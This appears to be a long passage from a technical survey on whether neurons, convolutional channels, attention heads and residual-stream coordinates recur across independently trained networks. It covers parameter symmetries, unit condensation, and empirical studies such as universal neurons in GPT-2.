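Earlier research had already explained two kinds of exception. In *Stochastic Collapse*, Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023) studied pairs of units in a layer that have identical incoming and outgoing weights. Each training step changes both units in the same way, so they stay identical. With common nonlinearities, a unit whose weights are all zero also stays at zero. Both conditions define sets of measure zero and violate minimality.

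Chen and colleagues showed that the noise in ordinary training can pull networks into these sets. Near such a set, the noise multiplies the network's distance from it by random factors instead of adding random amounts. A distance that alternately grows by half and shrinks by half has an average percentage change of zero, but it falls by a quarter every two steps, since $1.5 \times 0.5 = 0.75$. If the noise is strong enough, the distance shrinks even where the loss alone would push the units apart.

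They then trained two image classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-18, with the smooth nonlinearity GELU. In many layers they found large clusters of units with nearly identical incoming and outgoing weights. Higher learning rates generally left fewer independent units. In VGG-16, the share of independent units fell sharply where the number of channels doubles from 256 to 512, which suggests that many of the added channels were copies.

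Weight decay can have a similar effect without any noise. In *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a ReLU network with one hidden layer of 200 units on four data points from a function with two gates. The network fitted the points within about 450 passes through the data, while its units were still scattered. Weight decay then shrank the units until their sizes settled after around 16,000 passes. By 80,000 passes the units had formed tight groups, and the learned function was close to the target. The spread within the two main groups shrank roughly exponentially. *An overview of condensation phenomenon in deep learning* (2025) describes this grouping as a general tendency whose strength depends on the training settings.

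So trained networks do move towards places where minimality fails. This need not prevent the same units from recurring, because exact copies can be merged and dead units removed, after which the layer may well be minimal. The network of Xu and colleagues started with 200 different units and ended close to a network that needs only two. If a second network condensed around the same two gates, the two networks would match better than they did before training finished.

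Near-copies are harder to handle. Two units whose weights differ by 1 per cent count as separate, but the margin between them is so small that the approximate bound becomes useless. Merging them restores the margin but introduces an error in the next layer, which grows on the way back through the network. It also requires deciding how similar units must be to merge. Chen and colleagues counted units as identical if they differed by up to 10 per cent of their size.

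The other exceptions are harder to remove by merging, and the reply of Yamins and Nayebi is stronger here. The softplus example needs a weight of exactly $-1$, and neither *Stochastic Collapse* nor *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation* suggests a mechanism that would produce one. The hidden ReLU gates need no such mechanism, because they occupy whole regions.

Overparameterisation raises a related doubt, since a network with more units than it needs may not be minimal. Yamins and Nayebi suspect that real networks use much of their width, and they reply that redundant units can be deleted before the comparison. This works for units that are idle or duplicated. But a network can also use 150 gates where nine would nearly suffice, with each gate having its own effect on the output. Such a layer is minimal in their sense, and a network with nine gates can approximate its function but not equal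 it. Minimal layers therefore ensure that two networks have the same units only if their outputs agree more closely than such an approximation would.

### What the outputs must share

"Shared behaviour" here therefore requires an injective affine map that carries A's final-layer values onto B's for every input in the task's set. Equal accuracy is far from enough to ensure this. Two networks as accurate as the AlexNets of Li and colleagues, at about 58.7 per cent, could both be right on as few as 17.4 per cent of the images. Even if they chose the same label for every image, their scores below the top choice could be unrelated. For example, scores of 9, 1 and 0 give the same label as scores of 9, 0 and 8.

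Exactly equal probabilities for every label on every input would be enough, because they determine the scores for each input up to a shared constant, which subtracting the average score removes. Nearly equal probabilities are not always enough. Nielsen and colleagues constructed a case where they are not, even though the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two models' probabilities, shrinks to zero. Classifiers usually train on a closely related quantity, so two networks can both reach a very low loss without $e_s$ being near zero.

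A task that sets a numerical target for every output comes closer to meeting the requirement. If two networks compute $|x|$ exactly for all inputs between $-1$ and 1, their outputs are equal on that range. If they only have to classify inputs by whether $|x|$ is above 0.5, one can output $|x| - 0.5$ and the other $x^2 - 0.25$. Both outputs are positive exactly when $|x|$ is above 0.5, so both networks classify every input correctly, but no affine map relates their outputs.

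## Which parts of convolutional, recurrent and transformer networks must recur?

The theorems so far cover stacks of fully connected layers with ReLU or softplus units. Most networks used in practice also share weights across an image, reuse them over time or multiply signals together, which affects what counts as the same part in two networks. Yamins and Nayebi extend their results to convolutional and recurrent networks in outline, and to transformers in detail.

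### Convolutional channels

A convolutional layer is an affine map in which many of the weights are equal, so the proof for adjacent layers still works, with each channel at each position as a separate coordinate. A layer with 64 channels on a 10-by-10 grid has 6,400 coordinates, and the theorem matches all those that the task uses.

Because of the shared weights, a match at one position usually extends to the whole channel, so the natural counterpart to look for is a whole channel. In the first layer, a channel computes $w \cdot p + b$ from each image patch $p$, with the same filter $w$ and bias $b$ at every position. If a channel of B computes a fixed multiple of this for every patch at one position, and the patches vary in all directions, then B's filter and bias must be that same multiple of $w$ and $b$, and the match holds at every position. In deeper layers, this also requires the channels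 below to match in the same way at every position.

The two grids may be offset from each other. On a row of pixels, the filter $(1, 0, 0)$ copies each pixel's left neighbour, and $(0, 1, 0)$ copies the pixel itself. The two channels contain the same numbers one place apart, and the next layer can correct for the shift if its filters are wide enough. Comparing the channels only at equal positions would miss the match.

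Many convolutional networks also pool neighbouring positions by taking their average or maximum. A maximum brings in a switch of its own, since

$$\max(z_1, z_2) = z_2 + \rho(z_1 - z_2)$$

has a corner where the two positions tie, and this corner isn't the gate of any channel. Yamins and Nayebi therefore recommend comparing networks immediately before or after the pooling step, not across it.

### Recurrent networks and multiplicative gates

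A recurrent network applies the same weights at every time step. Unrolling it over time gives a feedforward network with tied weights, and the theorem applies to its ReLU or softplus units at any one step. To conclude that a unit of A corresponds to the same unit of B at every step, we need a single comparison map that works for all steps. Small errors can also build up over a long sequence.

This covers only recurrent networks whose units apply a nonlinearity to a weighted sum. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, also has multiplicative gates. As *A comparison of LSTM and GRU networks for learning symbolic sequences* (2021) describes, each memory cell has an input gate $i$, a forget gate $f$ and an output gate $o$. Each gate is a sigmoid of its own weighted sum of the current input and the previous output. With a candidate value $\hat c$, which is a tanh of another such sum, the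 cell's memory $c$ and output $h$ are

$$c_t = f_t\, c_{t-1} + i_t\, \hat c_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \tanh(c_t).$$

When an LSTM multiplies two signals, we can't double one and halve the other, because changing the weights can't double a sigmoid or a tanh for every input. We can reorder the cells, as long as each keeps its three gates and its candidate. We can also reverse a cell's sign by negating the candidate's weights and all the weights on the cell's output, which leaves its gates unchanged.

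The gated recurrent unit, or GRU, allows the same two changes. According to *Generalized Gated Recurrent Neural Networks for Nonlinear System Identification* (2026), it replaces the separate input gate with $1 - f$ and has another gate that scales the previous output inside the candidate's sum. So if a theorem on recurrence existed for LSTMs or GRUs, the recurring object would probably be a cell together with its gates, but there appears to be no such theorem. Sigmoid and tanh both have poles, so a proof like the one for tanh networks may be possible, but it would have to handle products of signals fed back over many steps.

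### MLP units in transformers

A transformer alternates between attention blocks, which move information between tokens, and MLP blocks, which process each token separately. An MLP block with ReLU or softplus units is an ordinary hidden layer, so the exact theorem and its $m/d$ bound apply to it if two networks agree at the block's input and output.

Few language models use either function. GPT-2, for example, uses GELU, which multiplies a preactivation $t$ by the probability that a standard normal variable is below $t$. Yamins and Nayebi expect the theorem for adjacent layers to extend to GELU, because its derivatives produce bell-shaped curves that a Fourier argument could separate, as in the softplus proof. GELU also satisfies $\varphi(t) - \varphi(-t) = t$, so mirrored units again need a separate condition. Tracing agreement back through several layers would require a new proof. One difficulty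 is that GELU dips below zero and rises again, so preactivations of $-0.5$ and about $-1.05$ both give $-0.154$.

Yamins and Nayebi think their method would carry over to tanh almost unchanged, with sign flips in place of ReLU's rescaling. The approximate version is harder, because a tanh unit with large preactivations barely responds to changes in them. ELU equals $t$ for positive inputs and $\alpha(e^t - 1)$ for negative ones. If a unit's preactivation crosses zero, the change of formula should fix both its sign and its scale. If it stays negative, the unit isn't fully determined, because we can add a constant $k$ to the preactivation, divide the outgoing weights by $e^k$ and correct the next bias without changing the network's output.

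Many newer models, including those built like Llama, have a multiplicative gate in each MLP unit. In the common SwiGLU design, a unit has two preactivations, $g$ and $u$, and outputs

$$\mathrm{SiLU}(g)\, u, \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(t) = \frac{t}{1 + e^{-t}}.$$

Here $g$ controls the gate and $u$ is the value that passes through it. *Symmetry-Compatible Principle for Optimizer Design* (2026) shows that we can reorder these units if the gate and value weights move together. We can also double any one unit's value weights and halve its outgoing weights, as *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) describes. But *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) points out that rescaling the gate weights changes the function, because $\mathrm{SiLU}(2t)$ isn't $2\,\mathrm{SiLU}(t)$. So the value's scale is free, as in a ReLU unit, but the gate's scale is fixed, as in a softplus unit.

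The free scale can affect training even though it doesn't change the function the network computes. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) applied such a rescaling to a 48-layer SwiGLU model. After a single run of each method, perplexity (a measure of prediction error) was 34.78 points higher with ordinary training than with a method that corrects for the scales.

The theorem doesn't extend to gated units without a further condition. *Gated MLPs as Symmetry-Broken Rank-1 Bilinear Attention* (2026) notes that exchanging the gate and value of a single unit generally changes its output. A pair of units can get round this:

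$$\mathrm{SiLU}(g)\,u - \mathrm{SiLU}(-g)\,u \;=\; gu \;=\; \mathrm{SiLU}(u)\,g - \mathrm{SiLU}(-u)\,g.$$

At $g = 1$ and $u = 2$, the left side is $1.462 + 0.538$ and the right side is $1.762 + 0.238$, so both equal 2. If A uses the pair on the left and B the pair on the right, the two blocks compute exactly the same function, yet every gate in one is a value in the other. For ordinary units, sign-noncancellation excludes mirrored groups that leave a linear term. A theorem for gated units would also have to exclude groups that leave a product, and no such theorem appears to exist yet.

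### Attention heads

An attention block contains several heads, each of which decides how much every token should draw on the others and what to copy from them. Let $X$ be the block's input, with one row per token. A head multiplies it by three weight matrices to get queries $XW_Q$, keys $XW_K$ and values $XW_V$. Its *attention pattern* $P$ and output $O$ are

$$P = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{X W_Q W_K^\top X^\top}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right), \qquad O = P\, X\, W_V W_O,$$

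where $d_h$ is the number of query coordinates and softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1.

The query and key matrices affect the result only through their product. For any invertible matrix $R$, we can replace $W_Q$ with $W_Q R$ and $W_K$ with $W_K R^{-\top}$, because

$$(W_Q R)\,(W_K R^{-\top})^\top = W_Q R R^{-1} W_K^\top = W_Q W_K^\top.$$

A query $(1, 2)$ and a key $(3, 1)$ have a dot product of 5. If $R$ adds the first query coordinate to the second, the query becomes $(1, 3)$, the key becomes $(2, 1)$, and their dot product is still 5. Similarly, any invertible $S$ cancels in $(W_V S)(S^{-1} W_O)$. *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (2026) contrasts this with ordinary MLPs, where each neuron can only be rescaled. In a head with 64 query and 64 value coordinates, $R$ and $S$ each contain 4,096 free numbers.

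Query, key and value coordinates therefore needn't recur. The pattern $P$ and output $O$ are unaffected by $R$ and $S$, so Yamins and Nayebi count two heads as the same if their patterns and outputs match on the task's inputs, with the outputs expressed in common coordinates. If the networks agree at the block's input and output, the share of A's heads that have a distinct partner in B satisfies

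$$\text{share of heads matched} \;\ge\; \frac{m_{\text{attn}}(\varepsilon)}{H},$$

where $H$ is the number of heads in A's block and $m_{\text{attn}}(\varepsilon)$ is the smallest number of used heads with which a network of that architecture can reach loss $\varepsilon$. If a block has 12 heads and the task requires nine, at least three quarters must recur. Yamins and Nayebi don't estimate $m_{\text{attn}}$ for any model.

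The bound requires three conditions:

- Every counted head has some behaviour that no other head in its network shares, and deleting it or merging it with another component would change the block's function.
- If a head of A and a head of B have the same pattern and output on the task's inputs, they are the same head up to $R$ and $S$.
- A single head of B reproduces all the distinctive behaviour of a head of A, instead of several heads doing so jointly.

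The second condition holds if the head has no spare internal coordinates and the inputs are varied enough that any relevant change to $W_Q W_K^\top$ or $W_V W_O$ would alter the attention pattern or output on at least one input.

The third is the most doubtful. Suppose that two heads have the same pattern $P$ and that each can copy only one direction of its input. In A, one head copies the first coordinate and the other the second. In B, the heads copy the two diagonal directions:

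$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} = \tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix} + \tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Both pairs of heads copy the whole input and produce the same total output, but neither of A's heads appears in B. Neither pair can be merged into a single head, because one head can't copy two directions here. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) also notes that heads can be split and mixed linearly.

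Yamins and Nayebi argue that joint matches of this kind are rare. If each proposed way of splitting a head puts at least one independent constraint on that head's weights, the networks that allow that split have measure zero. Two heads with randomly chosen weights would almost never have identical patterns. Trained heads might have nearly identical ones, though, and would then be hard to tell apart using the approximate version of the theorem.

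The first condition also excludes some heads that matter. A head that always attends to the previous token has a constant pattern, so its output is a linear function of $X$. Yamins and Nayebi include such a head in the block's linear part and don't count it. But only the heads move information between tokens in a standard attention block, so deleting this one could ruin the network. Similarly, a ReLU unit that is always on may be essential but has no gate to match.

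*Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) notes that rotary position encoding (RoPE) restricts the allowed changes. RoPE rotates pairs of query and key coordinates by an angle that depends on the token's position, at a different speed for each pair. $R$ must commute with all these rotations, so it can only rotate and rescale within each pair. In a head with 64 query coordinates, that leaves 64 free numbers instead of 4,096. Pairs of query and key coordinates could therefore be comparable across models with RoPE, even though single coordinates aren't. RoPE doesn't restrict the changes allowed to values.

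In grouped-query attention, several heads share one set of keys and values, so they must also share $R$. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (Nguyen and Montúfar, 2026) describes all the parameter changes that preserve the function of this design when its matrices have full rank and its heads are distinct. For deep networks with softmax attention, *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* lists as an open question whether the function determines the weights.

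### Coordinates of the residual stream

Each attention and MLP block adds its output to a running vector for each token, called the *residual stream*. The blocks apply nonlinearities to their own internal signals, but nothing applies one to the stream's coordinates separately. Suppose that a matrix $W$ takes its input from the stream $x$. We can replace $x$ with $Rx$ everywhere if we also replace $W$ with $WR^{-1}$, since

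$$(W R^{-1})(R x) = W x,$$

and multiply every matrix that adds to the stream by $R$. The network computes the same function, but if $R$ is a typical invertible matrix, every coordinate of the new stream is a mixture of all the old ones. The two streams are exactly weakly aligned and have no coordinate in common.

Real transformers don't allow every $R$, because each block first normalises the stream. Some models only divide the vector by a measure of its length. Dividing $(3, 4)$ by its length gives $(0.6, 0.8)$. If we double the first coordinate beforehand, we get $(6, 4)$, which becomes $(0.83, 0.55)$. Halving the first coordinate afterwards gives $(0.42, 0.55)$ instead of $(0.6, 0.8)$, so it doesn't undo the doubling. A rotation can still be undone after this division, because it preserves length. Standard layer normalisation also subtracts the average of the coordinates, so the rotation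 must leave the vector of all ones unchanged, as *Transformer models are gauge invariant* (2024) explains. For a stream with 768 coordinates, this still leaves 293,761 independent ways to rotate it. Yamins and Nayebi's argument assumes that any invertible change is possible, but its conclusion needs only a rotation that mixes the coordinates.

However, weak alignment of the stream can spread backwards. If two networks' streams agree up to an affine map after an MLP block, we can match the units in the block, subtract their contributions and recover the agreement before the block. The same procedure then works for the attention block. When the matched contributions cancel completely, Yamins and Nayebi's formula keeps the matrix of the comparison map the same across layers, and only the added constant can change. A demanding test would therefore be to fit one matrix at the last layer and check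 whether it also works at the first. Researchers who fit a new map at every layer allow much more freedom than the exact theorem does.

Layer normalisation can interfere with the subtraction. Because it removes the average, adding the same number to every coordinate of the stream has no effect on the block. Take an MLP unit with preactivation $g$ that adds $v\rho(g)$ to the stream, where every entry of $v$ is equal. Another network could start with $y + vg$ in place of $y$ and use a unit with preactivation $-g$:

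$$y + vg + v\rho(-g) = y + v\rho(g).$$

The outputs are the same, but $g$ is a curved function of $y$ because $g$ comes after the normalisation, so no affine map relates the two inputs. This case requires a specially chosen $v$ and an exactly mirrored unit, and Yamins and Nayebi argue that it is rare for a similar reason to joint matches between heads.

The backward argument also needs a starting point. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) proves that, under standard assumptions, models with the same behaviour have final-layer representations related by an invertible affine map. But a typical language model normalises its stream once more before computing its outputs. Equal outputs therefore cannot determine the average or length of each token's vector in the final stream, so they determine less than the theorem assumes.

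### Special coordinates in trained models

A rotated copy of a trained transformer looks different from the original, so the residual stream's coordinates are not arbitrary in practice. Tim Dettmers had found that some coordinates in large transformers reach values up to 20 times larger than any other. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, looked for the cause in a model with 200 million parameters. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates had outliers.

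Kurtosis measures this without a cut-off. It is 3 for a normal distribution and higher if a few values are extreme. If each feature lies in a random direction, a token's coordinates should look like samples from a normal distribution. The actual coordinates had a kurtosis far above 3, and a random rotation reduced it to almost exactly 3.

They considered three explanations and ran experiments on the first two:

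- *Layer normalisation.* Replacing it with a version that treats all rotations alike left the outliers in place.
- *Numerical rounding.* Rotating the whole trained model barely changed its loss of about 3.02, so its calculations don't depend on the original coordinates. Models trained with fixed random rotations between the stream and the blocks also learned equally well.
- *The optimizer.* Adam, the usual choice for language models, adjusts the step size for each weight separately, so it treats the coordinates differently from other directions.

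By elimination, Adam became the most likely cause. *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer* (Caples and Neuhaus, 2024) tested this directly by training the same 12-million-parameter model on children's stories twice, once with Adam and once with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which works the same way under any rotation. Excess kurtosis (the amount above 3) passed 100 with Adam and stayed near zero with SGD, though SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) kept Adam but rotated the gradients before computing step sizes, which effectively removed the outliers.

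So the special coordinates come from training, and the function doesn't require them. These experiments also don't show whether the same coordinates recur across models, since Adam could align features with the axes in every model, but different features each time.

de Varda and colleagues tested recurrence itself in 12 language models. They paired each coordinate of one model's stream with the most correlated coordinate of another's, then measured the correlation on new sentences. It averaged 0.27, compared with 0.25 when they first rotated one of the streams at random. The difference was small but had the same sign in all 12 pairs of models, and it was about as large between two seeds of Pythia-160M as between different architectures. A rotation fitted to maximise the match did far better than the original coordinates. Nearly all the agreement therefore survives a random rotation, and the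 coordinates add a little.

The stream coordinates' small advantage over random rotations still needs explaining, since Yamins and Nayebi's theory doesn't predict it. Between seeds of the same Pythia model, the advantage averaged 0.003 before training, which wasn't significant, and 0.014 at the end. De Varda and colleagues suggest that Adam may lead some coordinates to take most of their input from a few MLP units. If those units recur, the coordinates would behave partly like them. Training pairs of models with SGD, or with rotated gradients, would test this. If they're right, the advantage should disappear even if the MLP units still match.

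### Where to look for counterparts

A researcher who finds an important neuron in one transformer should look for its counterpart among the MLP hidden units of another, before the block adds its output to the residual stream. The search should cover several nearby layers, because the theorem for networks of different depths allows matching neurons to be at different depths. For gated units, the researcher should compare the gate and value preactivations separately, since their product can hide an exchange between them. The 18 neurons that Goodfire removed from Qwen3-32B are gated units, so no current theorem guarantees that they have counterparts, even in a second Qwen3-32B trained from another seed.

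A comparison of attention heads in two models can start with their attention patterns on the same text. If the patterns agree, the next step is to fit a map between the two residual streams and compare the heads' outputs. Models that tokenize text differently produce patterns of different sizes, which first need converting to a common unit such as words. If several heads have nearly the same pattern, it makes sense to compare their combined output before trying to match individual heads.

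A direction in one network's residual stream can have a counterpart in another's even if their individual coordinates don't match. Suppose $w \cdot x^A$ measures some property of the text in network A. If $x^B = Tx^A$ with $T$ invertible, then $(T^{-\top}w) \cdot x^B$ measures the same property in network B. Failing to match individual stream coordinates is weak evidence against recurrence elsewhere in the networks, and Yamins and Nayebi interpret negative results from vision transformers this way.

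## How often do individual units recur in trained networks?

Several research groups have searched trained networks for recurring units. They usually run two networks on the same inputs, record every unit's activity and match each unit in one network to the unit in the other whose activity correlates with it best. Correlation does not depend on the scale or average of a unit's activity, so doubling a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias does not change its correlations with the other network's units.

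This test is looser than the match in the exact theorem. At a correlation of 0.5, a common cut-off, one unit accounts for only a quarter of the other's variance. Correlation can also miss units that match under the theorem. Two ReLU units with preactivations $g$ and $-g$ have the same gate, but if $g$ is normally distributed around zero, their outputs have a correlation of $-0.47$.

### Shared and unshared channels in AlexNet

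Li and colleagues recorded the activation of each channel in their AlexNet-like networks at every image position over the whole ImageNet validation set. They compared each channel only with channels in the same layer of another network. The table gives the share of channels in one network that had no correlation above 0.5 with any of those channels.

| Convolutional layer | Channels | Share with no partner above 0.5 |
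|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 17% |
| 2 | 256 | 37% |
| 3 | 384 | 63% |
| 4 | 384 | 92% |
| 5 | 256 | 75% |

In the first layer, the correlations ranged from nearly 1 down to about 0.3. Seven of the eight best pairs in that layer stayed the same when correlation was replaced with mutual information, which also detects nonlinear relationships.

In this count, several channels could share a partner. When Li and colleagues required a separate partner for each channel, most of the good pairs stayed the same, but other channels often got much worse partners. This may be because the networks use different numbers of channels for the same features. If one network has six channels for faces and the other has five, the sixth must pair with an unrelated channel. Merging duplicates, as Yamins and Nayebi do, wouldn't solve this, because the six channels needn't be copies of one another.

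Some of the unmatched channels were blends of a few channels in the other network. Li and colleagues predicted each channel from a weighted sum of the other network's channels, with a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero. In the second layer, an average of 2.5 channels did almost as well as all 256, with a prediction error of 0.39 instead of 0.37. In the first layer, an average of 4.7 channels gave an error of 0.24, compared with 0.17 for all 96. In the three deeper layers, the error was between 0.43 and 0.48 even without the penalty, and they did not fully understand why.

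### A baseline for chance matches

The best of 384 candidates will correlate somewhat with almost any unit. Two layers that differ by a rotation also have correlated units, even if no unit recurs. Later studies therefore repeat the search after randomly rotating one network's layer, which keeps the information in the layer but replaces each unit with a blend of units. If the original units match better than the blends, the two networks' axes are at least partly aligned.

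*Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning* (Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla, 2025) cites an early use of this idea by Khosla and colleagues (2024), who reported shared axes in brains and in the second-to-last layers of trained networks.

Kapoor and colleagues then applied the test to every convolutional layer of four image classifiers. They trained each one twice on ImageNet, from different seeds, recorded the value at the centre of each channel's grid and paired the channels one to one. The table gives the lowest and highest correlations across each network's layers.

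| Network | Original channels | After a random rotation | Advantage of the original channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.20 to 0.72 | 0.15 to 0.58 | 10% to 202% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.23 to 0.79 | 0.14 to 0.74 | 3% to 181% |
| VGG-16 | 0.29 to 0.75 | 0.18 to 0.60 | 22% to 81% |
| VGG-19 | 0.29 to 0.80 | 0.17 to 0.56 | 42% to 90% |

The original channels matched better than the rotated ones in every layer, though the advantage was only 3 per cent in one layer of ResNet-50. With CIFAR-100, a smaller dataset, the largest advantage was 64 per cent, but the rotated channels matched slightly better in one ResNet-50 layer. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet without labels, rotation lowered the average score by 15 per cent.

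A layer can score 0.58 or even 0.74 after a rotation has destroyed its units, so much of a score such as 0.7 may come from information that the two layers share regardless of the choice of axes. A fitted rotation also aligned the layers better than pairing channels did, and almost as well as an unrestricted linear map. The channels therefore match partly, but less closely than the layers as a whole. This fits Brown and colleagues' finding that networks from different seeds don't converge on a common set of units, if "common" means nearly identical.

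Kapoor and colleagues suggest that ReLU helps create the shared axes. They argue that if two layers differ by a rotation and neither can have negative outputs, the rotation can only reorder the units. This holds only if the outputs cover enough of the available range, as Dorrell and colleagues' condition shows. The argument also depends on the layers differing by a rotation, which the experiment found to be roughly true but ReLU does not guarantee.

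Two vision transformers (ViT-B/16) trained from different seeds showed no shared axes, since rotation made no statistically detectable difference in any layer. Kapoor and colleagues attribute this partly to GELU. But they compared the vector that summarises the whole image, which is part of the residual stream, where no nonlinearity acts on single coordinates. They didn't examine the MLP units, which are the ones that would match across networks according to the theorems.

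They also looked at brain scans of four people who had seen the same 1,000 images. Matching single voxels, the small cubes of tissue a scanner can distinguish, aligned the brains about as well as a fitted rotation did. But each voxel contains very many neurons, so this is evidence about shared maps across the cortex, not about shared neurons.

### Universal neurons in GPT-2

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, counted recurring MLP neurons in language models. They used five versions of GPT-2 Small and five of GPT-2 Medium that differed only in their seeds, and also ran the test on Pythia-160M. After recording every neuron's output on 100 million tokens, they gave each neuron $i$ in the first version of a model an *excess correlation*:

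$$\text{excess}_i = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{m}\Big(\max_j r^{(m)}_{ij} - \max_j \bar r^{(m)}_{ij}\Big).$$

Here $r^{(m)}_{ij}$ is the neuron's correlation with neuron $j$ in another version $m$, and $\bar r^{(m)}_{ij}$ is its correlation with coordinate $j$ after a random, approximate rotation of each of $m$'s layers. Neuron or coordinate $j$ can be in any layer. If a neuron's best correlations average 0.75 and its best after rotation average 0.2, its excess is 0.55. Gurnee and colleagues call a neuron *universal* if its excess is above 0.5.

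In GPT-2 Medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons passed the test for recurrence. That is about 1.3 per cent, the same share as in Pythia-160M, compared with 4.2 per cent in GPT-2 Small. The paper concludes that single neurons are the wrong unit of analysis for most of what these networks do.

The percentages depend heavily on the cut-off, and Gurnee and colleagues say there is no principled way to choose one. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, compared five GPT-2 Small models in pairs over 5 million tokens, using several cut-offs. Three quarters of the way through training, only 11.3 per cent of neurons had an excess above 0.4, 5.7 per cent above 0.5 and 2.4 per cent above 0.6.

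The count may also include the same feature several times, since two neurons can have the same best partner. Gurnee and colleagues were surprised by how many universal neurons seemed to be duplicates, including 105 that respond to the token at the start of a text. When they compared the weights, they found very few exact copies, so the apparent duplicates may respond alike to common inputs but differently to rare ones.

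A neuron that recurred in one other version of GPT-2 Medium usually recurred in all of them. The highest and lowest of a universal neuron's four correlations differed by only 0.105 on average. Matching neurons in different versions also tended to lie at similar depths. Most universal neurons were rarely active and had large weights, and many had an obvious meaning. Some responded to a particular word, to a comma just before the current token, or to text about Canada. For 18 of the 26 letters, a universal neuron responded most strongly to the letter itself and less strongly to words beginning with it.

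Yamins and Nayebi suspect that tasks require a moderate or high fraction of a network's units. If this is right for GPT-2, and if the theorem extends to GELU, two versions of the model whose layers agreed closely enough would have far more matching neurons than Gurnee and colleagues found. They did not test how closely the layers agreed under a linear map, so we cannot tell from their count whether the layers differ too much or the task requires few neurons.

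### Does the share fall as models grow?

GPT-2 Medium has a smaller share of universal neurons than GPT-2 Small, and Gurnee and colleagues suggested that universality might decline with model size. They left the question open because they had no larger models trained from several seeds.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the baseline could produce the same trend. The score is the best real correlation minus the best correlation after rotation. If the second rises faster with model size than the first, the share of universal neurons falls even if the neurons match as well as before. They did not measure this effect, but proposed recomputing the shares with the same baseline for every model size.

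The baseline depends on how a model spreads its activity, which could change with the model's size. Suppose two layers have identical units that are uncorrelated and equally variable. With two units per layer, rotating one layer by 45 degrees leaves each unit with a best correlation of 0.71, so the excess is only 0.29 and a perfectly recurring unit fails the test. With 3,072 units, the best correlation after a rotation is only about 0.06, but it is about a third if the activity of those units varies in just 100 directions.

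The larger number of candidates in GPT-2 Medium matters much less. If the rotated correlations were independent draws from the same normal distribution, choosing the highest of 98,304 instead of the 36,864 in GPT-2 Small would raise the baseline by about 5 per cent, say from 0.20 to 0.21. In Nandan and colleagues' counts, raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.6 reduces the share by a factor of 2.4. At that rate, the baseline would have to be about 0.14 higher in GPT-2 Medium to explain the whole difference between the two models.

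Size is unlikely to be the only cause. Pythia-160M has the same number of layers and attention heads as GPT-2 Small, but its share of universal neurons is less than a third as large. The two models differ in their training data and other details.

Vision models don't show a clear trend with size either. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) gives each of 162 models a universality score and finds a correlation of 0.08 between that score and the number of parameters. For the 101 models with a reported ImageNet accuracy, the score's correlation with accuracy was 0.19, but it disappeared when calculated from the models' ranks. These scores describe whole models, so they don't show whether the share of recurring neurons changes with size.

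### When does the similarity appear?

Kapoor and colleagues compared pairs of image classifiers over their first ten epochs (passes through the training data). Most of the eventual similarity appeared during the first epoch, long before accuracy peaked. The same was true when they compared each early network with a fully trained one, and when the networks learned without labels. In Pythia models, similarity peaked after about 8 to 10 billion tokens and then levelled off or fell slightly, although the models kept improving until 300 billion tokens.

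They take this as evidence against the contravariance principle. They reason that if the need to solve the task made networks alike, similarity should keep growing as performance improves. They instead attribute the similarity to the statistics of the training data, the architecture and the early stages of learning.

The timing fits poorly with a simple version of the principle, but the inference drawn from it is too strong. An epoch of ImageNet contains more than a million labelled images, so a network has learned a good deal of the task by the end of it. Networks trained without labels also learn a task, which may require many of the same features. Yamins and Nayebi's bound is a minimum on how much two solutions share once they agree closely enough, so networks that become similar before then do not violate it.

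The similarity scores in this part of the study also come from Procrustes analysis, which gives the same result however one rotates a layer, so they can't show when matching units appear. Individual units could line up much later than the layers as a whole, or not at all.

Nandan and colleagues followed individual neurons during training. The share of universal neurons was 4.7 per cent at 100,000 steps, 5.6 per cent at 200,000 and 5.7 per cent at 300,000, which are a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through training. More than 80 per cent of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint stayed universal at the next, and in the last two layers more than 90 per cent did. Neurons in the middle layers changed status more often.

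Most of the recurrence had appeared by a quarter of the way through training, and the share then grew by about a fifth. Nandan and colleagues describe universal neurons as emerging early, but without a checkpoint before 100,000 steps, we can't tell when in that period they appeared. Some of the later growth could come from a change in the rotated baseline.

### Agreement before and after the nonlinearity

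The results also depend on where in a layer researchers record the activity. Thobani and colleagues found that linear maps between networks worked less well after each softplus than on the preactivations, a dip they call the *zippering effect*. Even a map that accounted only approximately for the softplus predicted the outputs better than plain linear regression did.

Studies of single units often correlate outputs, as Gurnee and colleagues did, while the theorems match preactivations. For ReLU units that are on about half the time, using outputs lowers the correlation only slightly, so it probably doesn't explain the low counts. If two normally distributed preactivations have a correlation of 0.9, their ReLU outputs have a correlation of 0.87, and 0.5 becomes 0.43. The loss can be much larger for units that are rarely on, because the output correlation then depends only on how well the preactivations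 agree at their highest values.

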